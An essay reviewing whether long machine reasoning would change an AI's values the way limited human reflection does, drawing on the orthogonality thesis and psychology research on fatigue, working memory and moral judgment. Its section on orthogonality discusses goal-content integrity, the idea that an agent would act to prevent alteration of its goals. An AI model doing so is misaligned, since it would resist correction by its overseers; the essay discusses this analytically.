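# Bounded human deliberation and extended machine reasoning about values

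## The question and the argument behind it

Reflection on values is thinking about what one wants and whether to keep wanting it. People do it in short stretches. Someone who begins to doubt that it is all right to eat animals may think about it for an evening, get tired, and go back to work the next morning without having resolved the doubt. An AI system could in principle pursue the same doubt through millions of words of written reasoning before acting. Would it revise its values roughly as people do, or would it reach conclusions that people rarely reach because they stop earlier? The answer matters for predicting how long reasoning will affect a machine's values, since most such predictions rely partly on how people reflect.

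A final value, or final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a person who likes orange juice for its taste but opens the car door only to get to the shop that sells it. Reflection is deliberation about one's own values that may change them.

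The machines are mostly reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A token is the unit of text such a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The reasoning budget is the number of tokens the model may use for reasoning before it answers. According to *Extended thinking*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developers who use older Claude models can set a budget of 1,024 tokens or more. Anthropic suggests starting at 16,000 or more for complex tasks and warns of timeouts above 32,000. The budget is a target, and the model may stop well short of it. Newer Claude models don't accept fixed budgets. The developer picks an effort level instead, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the highest level as having no constraint on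 depth. Since 32,000 tokens is somewhat more than twenty thousand words, reasoning that ran to millions of words would probably consist of many such stretches.

### Three things reflection can do

Reflection can lead to a better way to achieve a goal, a new interpretation of an old value, or a new value. Much of the disagreement about machine reasoning comes from failing to distinguish these outcomes.

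Finding a better means to a final value does not change that value. A woman who cares about relieving poverty might work out that she would do more good by working overtime and donating the pay than by spending her evenings at the soup kitchen. Nobody disputes that machines will find better means to their goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) took it for granted that an intelligent agent routinely changes its subgoals as it learns more.

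Reinterpreting a vague value keeps the words but changes what they require. Someone who has always believed in fairness may decide that it concerns people's chances in life rather than their incomes, and vote differently as a result. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that no goal is immune to this, because an agent understands its goal through its picture of the world, which changes as the agent learns. An agent could therefore come to act very differently without ever giving up its original goal. For example, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might have to decide whether an object with the right shape still counts as a paperclip after the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. Technical language doesn't remove the problem. The definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and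 a second, and each of those terms rests on a physical theory that could turn out to be confused. A modern chemist given a goal that mentions phlogiston would wonder whether to drop it or to guess what the people who set it would have wanted had they known better.

Replacing a final value is the more drastic change, in which the agent stops wanting one thing for its own sake and starts wanting another. Totschnig's example is a person who has devoted all her efforts to a political cause and then abandons it for her family. Bostrom mentions people who may not much like children when they decide to have one, but who expect to come to love the child for its own sake.

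An observer cannot easily tell whether someone has replaced a value or reinterpreted it. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they do not know precisely what those values are. If so, much apparent change is people discovering what they already valued. The woman who leaves politics for her family, for example, might have wanted to belong somewhere all along. All the human evidence has this ambiguity, which is one reason to be careful with claims about when people change their values.

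### Orthogonality, and why human value change comes into it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom, who gave the thesis its standard form, meant by intelligence something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He argued that a search for good plans can serve any goal, even counting the grains of sand on a particular island. He allowed for small exceptions: a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not how easily a developer could build in a given goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, on which nearly every pairing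 of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, on which nearly every pairing is possible in at least one environment.

The thesis alone doesn't settle whether an agent keeps its goal while it thinks. A companion claim, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, is that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them, so it has a reason to prevent their alteration. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) explains the mechanism in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips considers whether it should want to preserve ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips. Usually that means keeping its present goal. Most exceptions are strategic. For example, a stronger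 machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip machine changes its goal, or an agent might adopt a goal of keeping promises so that others will trade with it.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon observe that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision. By Bostrom's own definition, a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, which raises the question of what would stop it from doing the same. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but unwilling, or it might reflect but never revise them, or revise them but never act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reply that the human example counts against each of these explanations.

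Defenders of the standard view have mostly answered by explaining away the evidence from humans. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström listed messy human motivation among four possible weaknesses of the theory. By 2021 he saw human flexibility as "a symptom of the confusion that comes with the human condition". People, he argued, lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, and so they try out one after another. Totschnig grants that this is probably true of some people some of the time, but holds that others reorient their lives because their view of where value comes from has changed. The philosopher Leonard Dung offers two further replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. One is that the true final goals of human beings may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This preserves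 the comparison between people and machines, but leaves out nearly everything people mean by their values. His better reply is that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI systems but not in humans, because the training that fixes a machine's goals is separate from its reasoning.

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* concedes that people do change what look like final values, as when someone who never cared about slavery comes to think that it matters, but says they do so in a messy way that depends on the path they took. A machine, on this account, would use its existing preferences to decide what to become. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the underlying separation of intelligence from values, arguing that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That is plausible for organisms, but whether it also holds for systems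 that did not evolve is the point in dispute.

These writers argue about whether insight, confusion or biology causes human values to change. They pay little attention to how long the people concerned had been thinking.

### The argument

A different argument starts from how long people think, and it does not depend on whether human flexibility is a strength or a defect.

1. Human reflection usually ends because of its cost, before the question is settled.
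2. Where it ends affects which values people hold.
3. Machines face much lower costs per step of thought.
4. So machines may reflect well past the point at which people stop.

Conclusion: human patterns of value revision are weak evidence about machine patterns.

This is ordinary caution about extrapolation. All observed human reflection has been done in interrupted stretches by people with other things to do, and the prediction is about a case far outside that range.

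Premise 1 would fail if people usually stopped deliberating because they had answered the question. The obvious test is to remove the constraints (lack of time, fatigue, limited working memory, and social disapproval of unpopular conclusions) and see whether people continue. If they still stop at the same point, the constraints were not what stopped them. Asking people why they stopped is a poor substitute, because someone who finds a question tiring has a motive to say it is settled.

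Premise 2 would fail if further thought didn't change people's values. Some values surely wouldn't change; Dung's example is breathing. The premise would also fail if upbringing and temperament determined nearly all of people's values and reflection only supplied reasons for them afterwards. In the premise's favor, the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book reports that several people its authors know trace their adult outlook to a specific thought they had on a specific day at about age six, and doubt they would have had the same thought later that week. If they are right, small differences in what a person happens to think through can matter a great deal. But these are adults' guesses about their childhoods, so they illustrate the premise more than they support it.

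Premise 3 looks the safest, though the low price of a token does not establish it. The premise depends on the resources a step of thought uses relative to what is at stake, and a step of machine reasoning may accomplish less than a step of human reasoning. Anthropic also charges for reasoning tokens and tells developers to expect longer waits and diminishing returns from larger budgets. The premise would fail if a machine's time turned out to be so valuable for other work that spending an hour of it on the machine's values sacrificed as much overall as spending an hour of a person's time.

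The word "may" matters in premise 4 because low computing costs make long reflection possible but don't ensure that it happens. Häggström regards it as an open question how often even a superintelligent system would reflect on its final goals, and thinks the answer may depend on how its designers build it. Current Claude models vary how much they reason about each request by judging whether more reasoning would improve the answer, within the effort level the developer has chosen. Both the judgement and the effort level concern the task at hand, and few customers will want to pay for a model to question its own values. The premise fails if training, the people paying for the machine's use, or the machine's own habits end its reflection about as early as ours ends. This is plausible for a system that learned from human writing, since it might stop reasoning about a moral question roughly where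 an essayist would.

Besides the four premises, the conclusion requires that thinking past the point where humans stop leads to values that the earlier thinking does not already indicate. If long reflection converged on the same values from any starting point, human reflection would still show where it was heading even though it ends early, and it would be fairly good evidence about the values machines would reach.

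The conclusion weakens Müller and Cannon's inference that because people revise their goals, a machine would too. It equally weakens the comforting inference that because decent people generally stay decent when they reflect, a well-behaved machine will stay well-behaved however long it reflects. It is compatible with Häggström's picture, in which a machine with one clear goal could reason for a million words and end with the same goal. The human record still shows that such change is possible, since at least one kind of intelligent agent changes what look like its final values. But if the argument is sound, we cannot infer from that record how often machines would change theirs or what values they would end up with.

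The argument also doesn't imply that a machine's values would be better or worse than ours. Longer reflection might correct a prejudice that a tired person leaves in place, or it might build on a small early mistake and lead to a conclusion that nobody would endorse. Deciding whether the resulting values were better or worse would require a standard for judging values, which the premises don't contain.

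## What stops people from thinking further about their values

No one seems to have tested premise 1 directly by removing the constraints on people's reflection and seeing whether they continue. Psychologists and neuroscientists have instead studied speed, working memory, fatigue and social disapproval one at a time, mostly with tasks unrelated to values. The quality of the measurements varies a lot. The results on working memory are fairly solid, but the most famous result about fatigue has mostly not held up.

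### Speed

People think slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information throughput of human behavior at about 10 bits per second, where a bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Their simplest derivation uses a very good typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. It is tempting to work out the information in each keystroke from the number of keys on the keyboard, but English is so predictable that the next letter carries only about one bit. Typists rely on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. So the rate is

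2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

People process information at roughly 10 bits per second even in tasks that don't require quick movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Since a cube has roughly 2^65 arrangements, the competitor took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed about 5 bits per second. The rates in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading and object recognition near the top, so 10 is only a rough summary. Many of the rates also come from champions. The average typist in a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers typed 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024), which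 works out to about 4 bits per second.

The main published criticism of the figure comes from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they object that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which accounts for most of the information a person processes. This objection matters little here because reflection on values is deliberate. Sauerbrei himself told The New York Times that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

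A more important worry for reflection is that the figure counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, as Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. Whether people also have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never shows up in behavior is an open empirical question. Every task in the survey also has a correct answer, which experimenters use to separate signal from noise. Doubts about eating animals have no such answer to check against, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to resolve one.

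As a rough conversion, someone who reasons in words at the speed of that fast typist gets through a million words in about 139 hours. That is three and a half weeks of full-time work, or most of a year at three hours a week. So people think fast enough to give a million words of thought to whether it is all right to eat animals, but they can't think hard about anything else during those hours, because they can follow only one line of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have an enormous advantage.

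### Working memory

Working memory is the small set of things a person can keep in mind and work on at once. The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) revised this to about four. The estimates differ largely because people can combine items into groups, which psychologists call chunks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the example of eight words, among them "dog", "yellow", "city" and "park", which are hard to remember separately but much easier to remember as four phrases such as "yellow dog" and "city park". Cowan's estimate applies when people have little chance to form chunks or rely on long-term memory.

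Later work has slightly lowered the estimate of how many chunks people can hold in working memory and made it harder to interpret. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which Cowan and Zhijian Chen stopped people from silently repeating the words they had to remember. The participants then recalled about three chunks, whether a chunk was one word or a well-learned pair. In other conditions, where people had to recall lists in strict order, the total number of words mattered more than the number of chunks. Most current theories attribute the limit to attention, which can keep only a few items active at once, though *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure that resource.

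Four is not many for a moral question. Suppose a woman is trying to decide whether to go on eating meat, and that these considerations seem relevant to her:

- how much farmed animals suffer
- whether fish suffer at all
- whether painless killing wrongs an animal that has lived well
- whether one person's shopping changes what farms produce
- what she would say about a human being with the mental abilities of a pig
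- her health
- the livelihoods of farm workers
- meals with her family
- the fact that nearly everyone she respects eats meat

She can't hold all nine considerations in mind at once unless she groups them. They form 36 pairs. If she can hold four considerations at a time, she sees six pairs at once, so she needs at least six sets of four to compare every consideration with every other. Some of them interact in threes. For example, how much her shopping matters depends both on whether it changes production and on whether the animals suffer, and she then has to weigh it against the family meals. She would need at least 21 sets of four to cover all 84 possible combinations of three.

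Grouping has a drawback here that it doesn't have in a memory test. If she files the first three considerations under "harm to animals", she frees up memory but stops seeing that the case for fish is weaker than the case for pigs. Writing the list down works better, because she only has to keep a few considerations in mind at a time. She still has to compare them in small batches and remember roughly how the earlier batches came out, but given enough time she could get through the whole list. So the memory limit makes moral reflection piecemeal and slow, but doesn't stop it.

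The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, and writing them down does not solve this problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his figure that 140 independent beliefs produce about 1.4 tredecillion cases to check, a 43-digit number, which would take an extremely fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia calls these cases pairs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is 2^140, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.) An exhaustive check of this sort is out of reach for machines too, so neither people nor AI systems will stop reflecting because they have checked everything.

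### Fatigue

For about two decades, the leading theory of mental fatigue was ego depletion, which the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. It holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. If this were right, thinking against one's habits and wishes would use up that resource, and a person who had spent the day being patient with customers would have little of it left for moral questions.

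The standard experiment gives one group a first task that requires self-control and another group an easy version, then compares the groups on a second task. Hundreds of studies reported that the first group did worse. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that their meta-analysis of the published studies found an average effect of d = 0.62, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations between the groups' averages. A second meta-analysis corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and found an effect close to zero.

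Two large replications followed. In the first, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), Martin Hagger and colleagues tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. The depletion group had to press a button when a word contained an "e", but hold back if another vowel was nearby, while the control group responded to every "e". The effect was d = 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that participants had no habit of responding to the letter and therefore no impulse to override. They had approved the task beforehand, but in a reply quoted in Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, they said they had felt pressured and had not meant to accept it as a definitive test. They promised a multi-laboratory study of their own.

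*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, using tasks that experts on depletion had proposed. The effect was d = 0.06, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of about the size the researchers expected. With an effect of 0.62, a randomly chosen depleted person does worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 67 percent of the time. With an effect of 0.06, this falls to about 52 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

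After two attempts of this size, it is hard to believe that a quarter of an hour of self-control drains anything that matters much for what a person does next, but some people still think the question is open. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, complain that 16 of the 36 laboratories measured self-control by asking people to estimate quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon, which doesn't obviously require self-control. They add that crossing out every "e" for many minutes is boring, and that coping with boredom may have tired the control group as well. These are reasonable complaints about the tasks. Vohs and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis, a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue.

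People do still get tired of thinking. Robert Kurzban, Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2013) offered a different explanation for this in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*. The mental capacities that people use for hard thinking can serve only a few purposes at once, so using them on one task means giving up the next best use. On their account, the feeling of effort is the mind's running estimate of that loss, not a sign that some resource has run out. The feeling grows as the present task becomes less rewarding or the alternatives look better, and it pushes the person to switch. The woman with the nine considerations feels tired of them after an hour because she made no progress in the last twenty minutes and could be reading a novel instead.

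This account is attractive because it explains why a reward can restore performance. In *Mechanisms of self-control failure* (2003), Mark Muraven and Elisaveta Slessareva reported that depleted participants did as well as rested ones if they expected payment or believed that their effort would help others. This result supports the account less than it seems to, because the depletion effect may be close to zero, which would leave little for a reward to remove.

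The account also has trouble explaining why many people don't enjoy thinking even when they have nothing else to do. In *Just think*, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014) left participants alone in a bare room with only their thoughts for 6 to 15 minutes. Most did not enjoy it much. In one of the studies, the room contained a button that delivered an electric shock, which the participants had earlier said they would pay to avoid, and 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women pressed it at least once. If effort reflected only the available alternatives, thinking in an empty room should have felt easy. Kurzban and colleagues could reply that the mind keeps registering the value of what is outside the room. Thinking about nothing in particular for a few minutes is also not much like working on a question one cares about. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that free time is all people need to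 reflect.

A day of demanding mental work may also affect the brain physically. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (2022), Antonius Wiehler and colleagues had 40 people do memory and attention tasks for more than six hours. Twenty-four did a hard version and 16 did an easy one. The researchers used magnetic resonance spectroscopy to measure the concentrations of chemicals in the brain. By the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate, a signalling chemical that disrupts brain function in excess, in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in cognitive control. Their choices between rewards had also shifted toward money that came sooner and took less effort. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that the buildup makes further control harder until the brain clears it. The sample is small, and although glutamate and choices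 changed together, the study doesn't show that one caused the other.

The idea that a few minutes of effort can empty a small store of mental energy has failed its best tests. The surviving account is that tired people can keep thinking but become less and less willing to. The pure opportunity-cost version, which attributes this reluctance only to the value of doing something else, is plausible but not well tested, and Wiehler's results suggest that part of the cause is metabolic. Fatigue therefore explains very well why someone stops reflecting at eleven at night, but not why they don't return to the question on Saturday morning, when they are less tired. The explanation for that must be either other demands on Saturday or some reason to avoid the question.

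### Unwelcome conclusions

Fear of other people's disapproval is one reason people don't think further about their values. It can discourage them from voicing a conclusion, or from pursuing a line of thought in the first place.

In *Morality and conformity* (2013), Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins tested how a group affects the moral judgments people voice. Participants judged moral dilemmas either alone or among actors who posed as fellow participants and often gave the unusual answer. Those in the group judged acts that most people allow to be less permissible when the actors objected, and acts that most people condemn to be more permissible when the actors approved. Because participants answered in front of the group, the experiment doesn't show how many had changed their minds and how many only went along with the group.

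In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, Jeremy Frimer, Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl (2017) asked supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage to choose between reading arguments for their own side, with a chance of winning $7, and reading arguments for the other side, with a chance of winning $10. A majority on both sides chose the chance at the smaller prize. In a later study in the same paper, people said they expected hearing the other side to be frustrating and tiring, and to damage their relationship with the person speaking. The experiment shows that people will give up something to avoid opposing arguments, but it shows little about how much they would give up, because they lost only a chance at an extra three dollars. People are probably a good deal more reluctant to pursue a thought when the unwelcome conclusion would require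 them to leave a church or tell a spouse that their way of life is wrong.

Thinking privately avoids some of this. But many conclusions about values are of little use to someone who can't act on them, and other people usually notice when someone does. For example, a woman who decides to stop eating meat will have to give her family some explanation at dinner.

### Capacity limits and prices

Some obstacles to reflection are capacity limits, which no amount of motivation removes, while others are burdens that a motivated person can accept. The capacity limits include the speed of deliberate thought, the restriction to one line of thought at a time, and the three or four items that working memory can hold. The burdens include fatigue, disapproval and the time that reflection takes. Capacity limits lengthen that time by increasing both the number of steps and the duration of each. The more burdensome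 each step is, the sooner it generally makes sense to stop.

People stop reflecting on their values at different points, so mental capacity isn't what ends reflection. Some philosophers think about what is valuable for their whole adult lives, with the same working memory as everyone else. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Peter Singer defended a version of utilitarianism based on satisfying preferences. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended a version based on pleasure and suffering instead. Singer had still not settled the question of what is good for its own sake after three decades of professional work.

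Philosophers can keep thinking about their values largely because universities pay for their time and colleagues may admire an odd conclusion that would upset their families. A Carthusian monk also has time to think, since he spends most of the day alone in a cell and the monastery provides food and shelter. But if he reasons his way out of the faith, he stands to lose his home, his companions and his vocation together. Much contemplative practice also aims at prayer or at quieting the mind, rather than at reconsidering what to value. Monks show that people can sustain attention to ultimate questions for decades, but they are poor evidence of what people would conclude if every conclusion had the same social consequences.

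The professional case also affects the comparison with machines. A philosopher who thinks for four hours a day, 250 days a year, for forty years puts in 40,000 hours, or about 288 million words at the typist's speed. Most of it will concern teaching, other people's arguments and questions unrelated to the philosopher's own values, but even one percent comes to nearly three million words. So a machine that reasoned about its values for a few million words would do far more than most people but no more than some people have done, at least in total length. The record of human thinking at that length is thin and comes from an unusual group.

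Philosophers are an unusual group, which limits what we can infer from them about premise 1. People who enjoy arguing about ethics become philosophers, so we can't infer that an accountant with a philosopher's salary and free time would also keep going. He might be satisfied with the answer he has. Philosophers do show that humans are capable of far more reflection than most people do, so lack of capacity doesn't explain why the rest of us stop. The remaining explanations are the demands of reflection, such as time and lost income, and satisfaction with one's answers. People's own reports can't reliably separate the two. On balance, the evidence favors premise 1 for people who still feel doubt when they put it aside, but it is hardly relevant to people who feel none.

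## What changes when people reflect for longer

Stopping reflection early affects people's values only if further thought would have changed them, which is premise 2 of the argument. Psychologists can test this by randomly assigning people to think for a shorter or longer time, or to consider better or worse arguments, and then comparing their answers. They have run many such experiments, mostly with moral dilemmas and delays of at most a few minutes. Almost all measure verdicts on particular cases, not final values. Someone can change a verdict and keep the same values, for instance after noticing something new about the case, so values probably change less than these experiments suggest.

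### A few more minutes

In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) gave 67 psychology students ten dilemmas and asked whether the proposed action in each was morally right. Half the students had at most eight seconds to answer, and the rest had to wait three minutes before answering. In three of the dilemmas, someone saves several people by directly harming an innocent person, for example by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The hurried students rejected these actions 52 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the students who waited (r = 0.31, a medium effect by the usual convention). Time made no detectable difference in the other seven dilemmas. In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig told 80 students either to answer quickly and intuitively or to take as long as they liked. In the same three dilemmas, the students told to answer quickly rejected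 the actions 50 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the others (r = 0.24).

These results fit a theory associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene. On this theory, a fast emotional reaction produces deontological verdicts, which respect rights and duties even at the cost of a worse outcome. Slower reasoning can override that reaction and produce consequentialist verdicts, which favor the best outcome. (Psychologists also call these verdicts utilitarian.)

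But three minutes of thought had no more effect than a few seconds. The students who could take as long as they liked took 12 seconds on average, and their verdicts matched those of the students who had to wait three minutes. Another 34 students spent the three minutes on a distraction and then answered intuitively, and they also rejected 31 percent of the actions. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought produced the effect in that group. Extra time seems to have its full effect on the average verdict within about ten seconds.

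Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had participants read about consensual sex between adult siblings, followed by a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people given extra time to reflect. If this result were reliable, it would be good evidence for premise 2, because it would mean that people who stop reflecting too soon fail to recognize the strength of good arguments.

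*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger replications with Czech students, neither of which found the effect. The students had either no time or two minutes to think about the argument. In the first replication (347 students), neither the delay nor the strength of the argument mattered. In the second (717 students), the strong argument did slightly better, but two minutes of reflection didn't increase its advantage. Paxton and colleagues had also reported that people gave more utilitarian verdicts after working through the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. FORRT's entry of the same title, in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to reproduce that result, both of which failed.

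In another well-known study, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) had people in groups of four decide how much money to contribute to a common project, and reported that those who had to decide quickly gave more. Bouwmeester and colleagues combined 21 replications in *Registered Replication Report* (2017). Across all participants, those who were hurried gave 0.37 percentage points less than the others, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data.

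The replication also suggests that the original result came from excluding people who broke the time limits. About 66 percent of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 7.5 percent of those in the delay condition answered too early. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded these people, as the original analysis had done, a difference of about 10 points appeared. The exclusions left unusually fast deciders in the time-pressure condition, who may well have been more generous to begin with. The same problem affects any comparison between people who happen to think for a long time and people who don't. It is not a serious worry for Suter and Hertwig's study, since only three of their students missed a deadline, each on a single dilemma.

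Even if a few minutes of reflection do change verdicts, the direction is unclear. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* describes three experiments in which some participants thought about reasons for their choices. The experiments had 165, 249 and 503 participants, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2025) in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. In standard dilemmas, thinking about reasons had no discernible effect on how often people preferred the utilitarian option. But a statistical model that separates concern for consequences, concern for moral norms and a general preference for doing nothing showed that participants who thought about reasons paid more attention to norms, which is roughly the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. Byrd and Conway, in *Not all who ponder count costs*, found that people who reflect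 more on logical problems have both stronger deontological and stronger utilitarian tendencies.

### How often reasons change a verdict

Extra time might do little because people have nothing new to think about. Giving them reasons is a fairer test, but many psychologists have expected that to fail too. One reason is moral dumbfounding, in which people maintain a moral judgement although they can't give a reason for it. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues described it in 2000, using cases such as harmless incest. The finding influenced Haidt's social intuitionist model (2001), which holds that people usually make moral judgements by intuition and then reason to defend them.

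Critics doubt that these people lack reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found almost no dumbfounding after excluding participants who believed that the act might cause harm or that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. *Reasons or rationalizations* replies that people may endorse a reason that didn't guide their judgement. This seems right, but people may also have had a reason that they couldn't state on demand. Dumbfounding is therefore weak evidence about whether more thought would change anyone's mind.

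A more direct test is to ask people for a decision, give them reasons, and ask again. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues did this with moral dilemmas in *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018). Participants chose one of two options and then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their decision more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small. Most people kept their first decision whatever they read, and that decision predicted the final one much better than the reasons did.

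In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure with 3,001 people and five political questions, such as whether to permit fracking and whether to return to the gold standard. Of the 1,000 people who rated eight reasons on each side, 85 changed their position. Many of the others became more confident. People who kept their position rated the reasons for their own side higher, by about 1.8 points on average on a nine-point scale.

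People can favor their own side's reasons without being biased. If someone opposes fracking because the arguments against it convinced her years ago, she should rate those arguments highly. But 234 of the people who read both sides and kept their position had said that no reasons influenced their initial choice, and they still favored their own side's reasons by about 1.4 points. Earlier deliberation can't easily explain that preference, unless they had forgotten deliberating.

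How often people changed their minds depended a lot on the topic. Across all three sets of reasons, about 18 percent switched on the gold standard but only 5 percent on drone strikes. Few participants probably had a settled opinion about the gold standard. If so, we should expect reflection to have more effect on questions people haven't considered than on those they often argue about.

People sometimes change their moral judgments for no reason. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about the same dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. People who changed their answer between the first and second rounds were more likely than others to change again by the third. Scores on tests of reflectiveness didn't predict who changed, and few of the changes came from people who said they had thought or talked more about a case. So when someone gives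 a new answer a week later, the change may well be random variation rather than the result of reflection.

People do respond to one demand of reasoning, which is to treat like cases alike. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. In the first round, 62 percent of the pairs received different ratings. When people judged the cases again, they fully resolved 46 percent of these inconsistencies, left 30 percent unchanged and made 7 percent worse. Seeing both cases on one screen reduced inconsistency scores by 38 percent on average, compared with 23 percent for people who saw the cases separately again (d = 0.27). Asking people directly whether their first answers were consistent brought the reduction to 48 percent, but the further gain was not statistically significant.

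This is the best short-term evidence that reconsideration does something useful. It also suggests that how people reconsider matters as well as how long they spend, since comparing two cases side by side is easy, but people rarely do it on their own. Another person can also help. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, found in samples of 814 and 1,623 that people recognize inconsistency in others' judgements more readily than in their own. But finding an inconsistency doesn't settle which judgement to give up, so two people could both become consistent and end up disagreeing more.

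### Rationalisation can also change minds

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) gives evidence that reasoning can change people's views even when they are only defending a verdict. The study used choice blindness, a method in which experimenters secretly reverse some of a participant's answers and present the altered answers as the participant's own. People often fail to notice and go on to justify opinions they never expressed. In two experiments, the first with 140 people, participants' false beliefs about their earlier attitudes and the arguments they made up in support led to lasting changes in what they thought.

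So rationalisation can affect which views people reach through reflection. A person who invents a defence of a view may come to hold it more firmly, or to hold it for the first time. This supports premise 2, but the change depends on which view the person happened to be defending. More reflection of this kind would change people's values without making them better informed.

### A career in philosophy and an hour on meat

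Professional philosophers have thought about moral cases for years, so their judgments offer some evidence about much longer reflection. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged, in random order, two versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death saves five others. They also chose between a safe and a risky program for responding to a disease or a nuclear accident. Some read that the safe program would save 200 of 800 people, and others read that 600 would die. People tend to prefer the safe program when they read about lives saved and the risky one when they read about deaths.

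The philosophers' verdicts depended on the order and the wording at least as much as everyone else's did. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or expertise on the issue. In an earlier study, the order of the cases had also affected whether philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. This is more troubling than a shift in a single verdict, because people use principles to decide many later cases.

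Fifteen seconds is a weak test of reflection, but the philosophers had also spent years thinking about ethics, and irrelevant details of how a case was presented still affected their verdicts. The results don't show whether those years changed what the philosophers value, because nobody compared their values with those they would have held after a different career.

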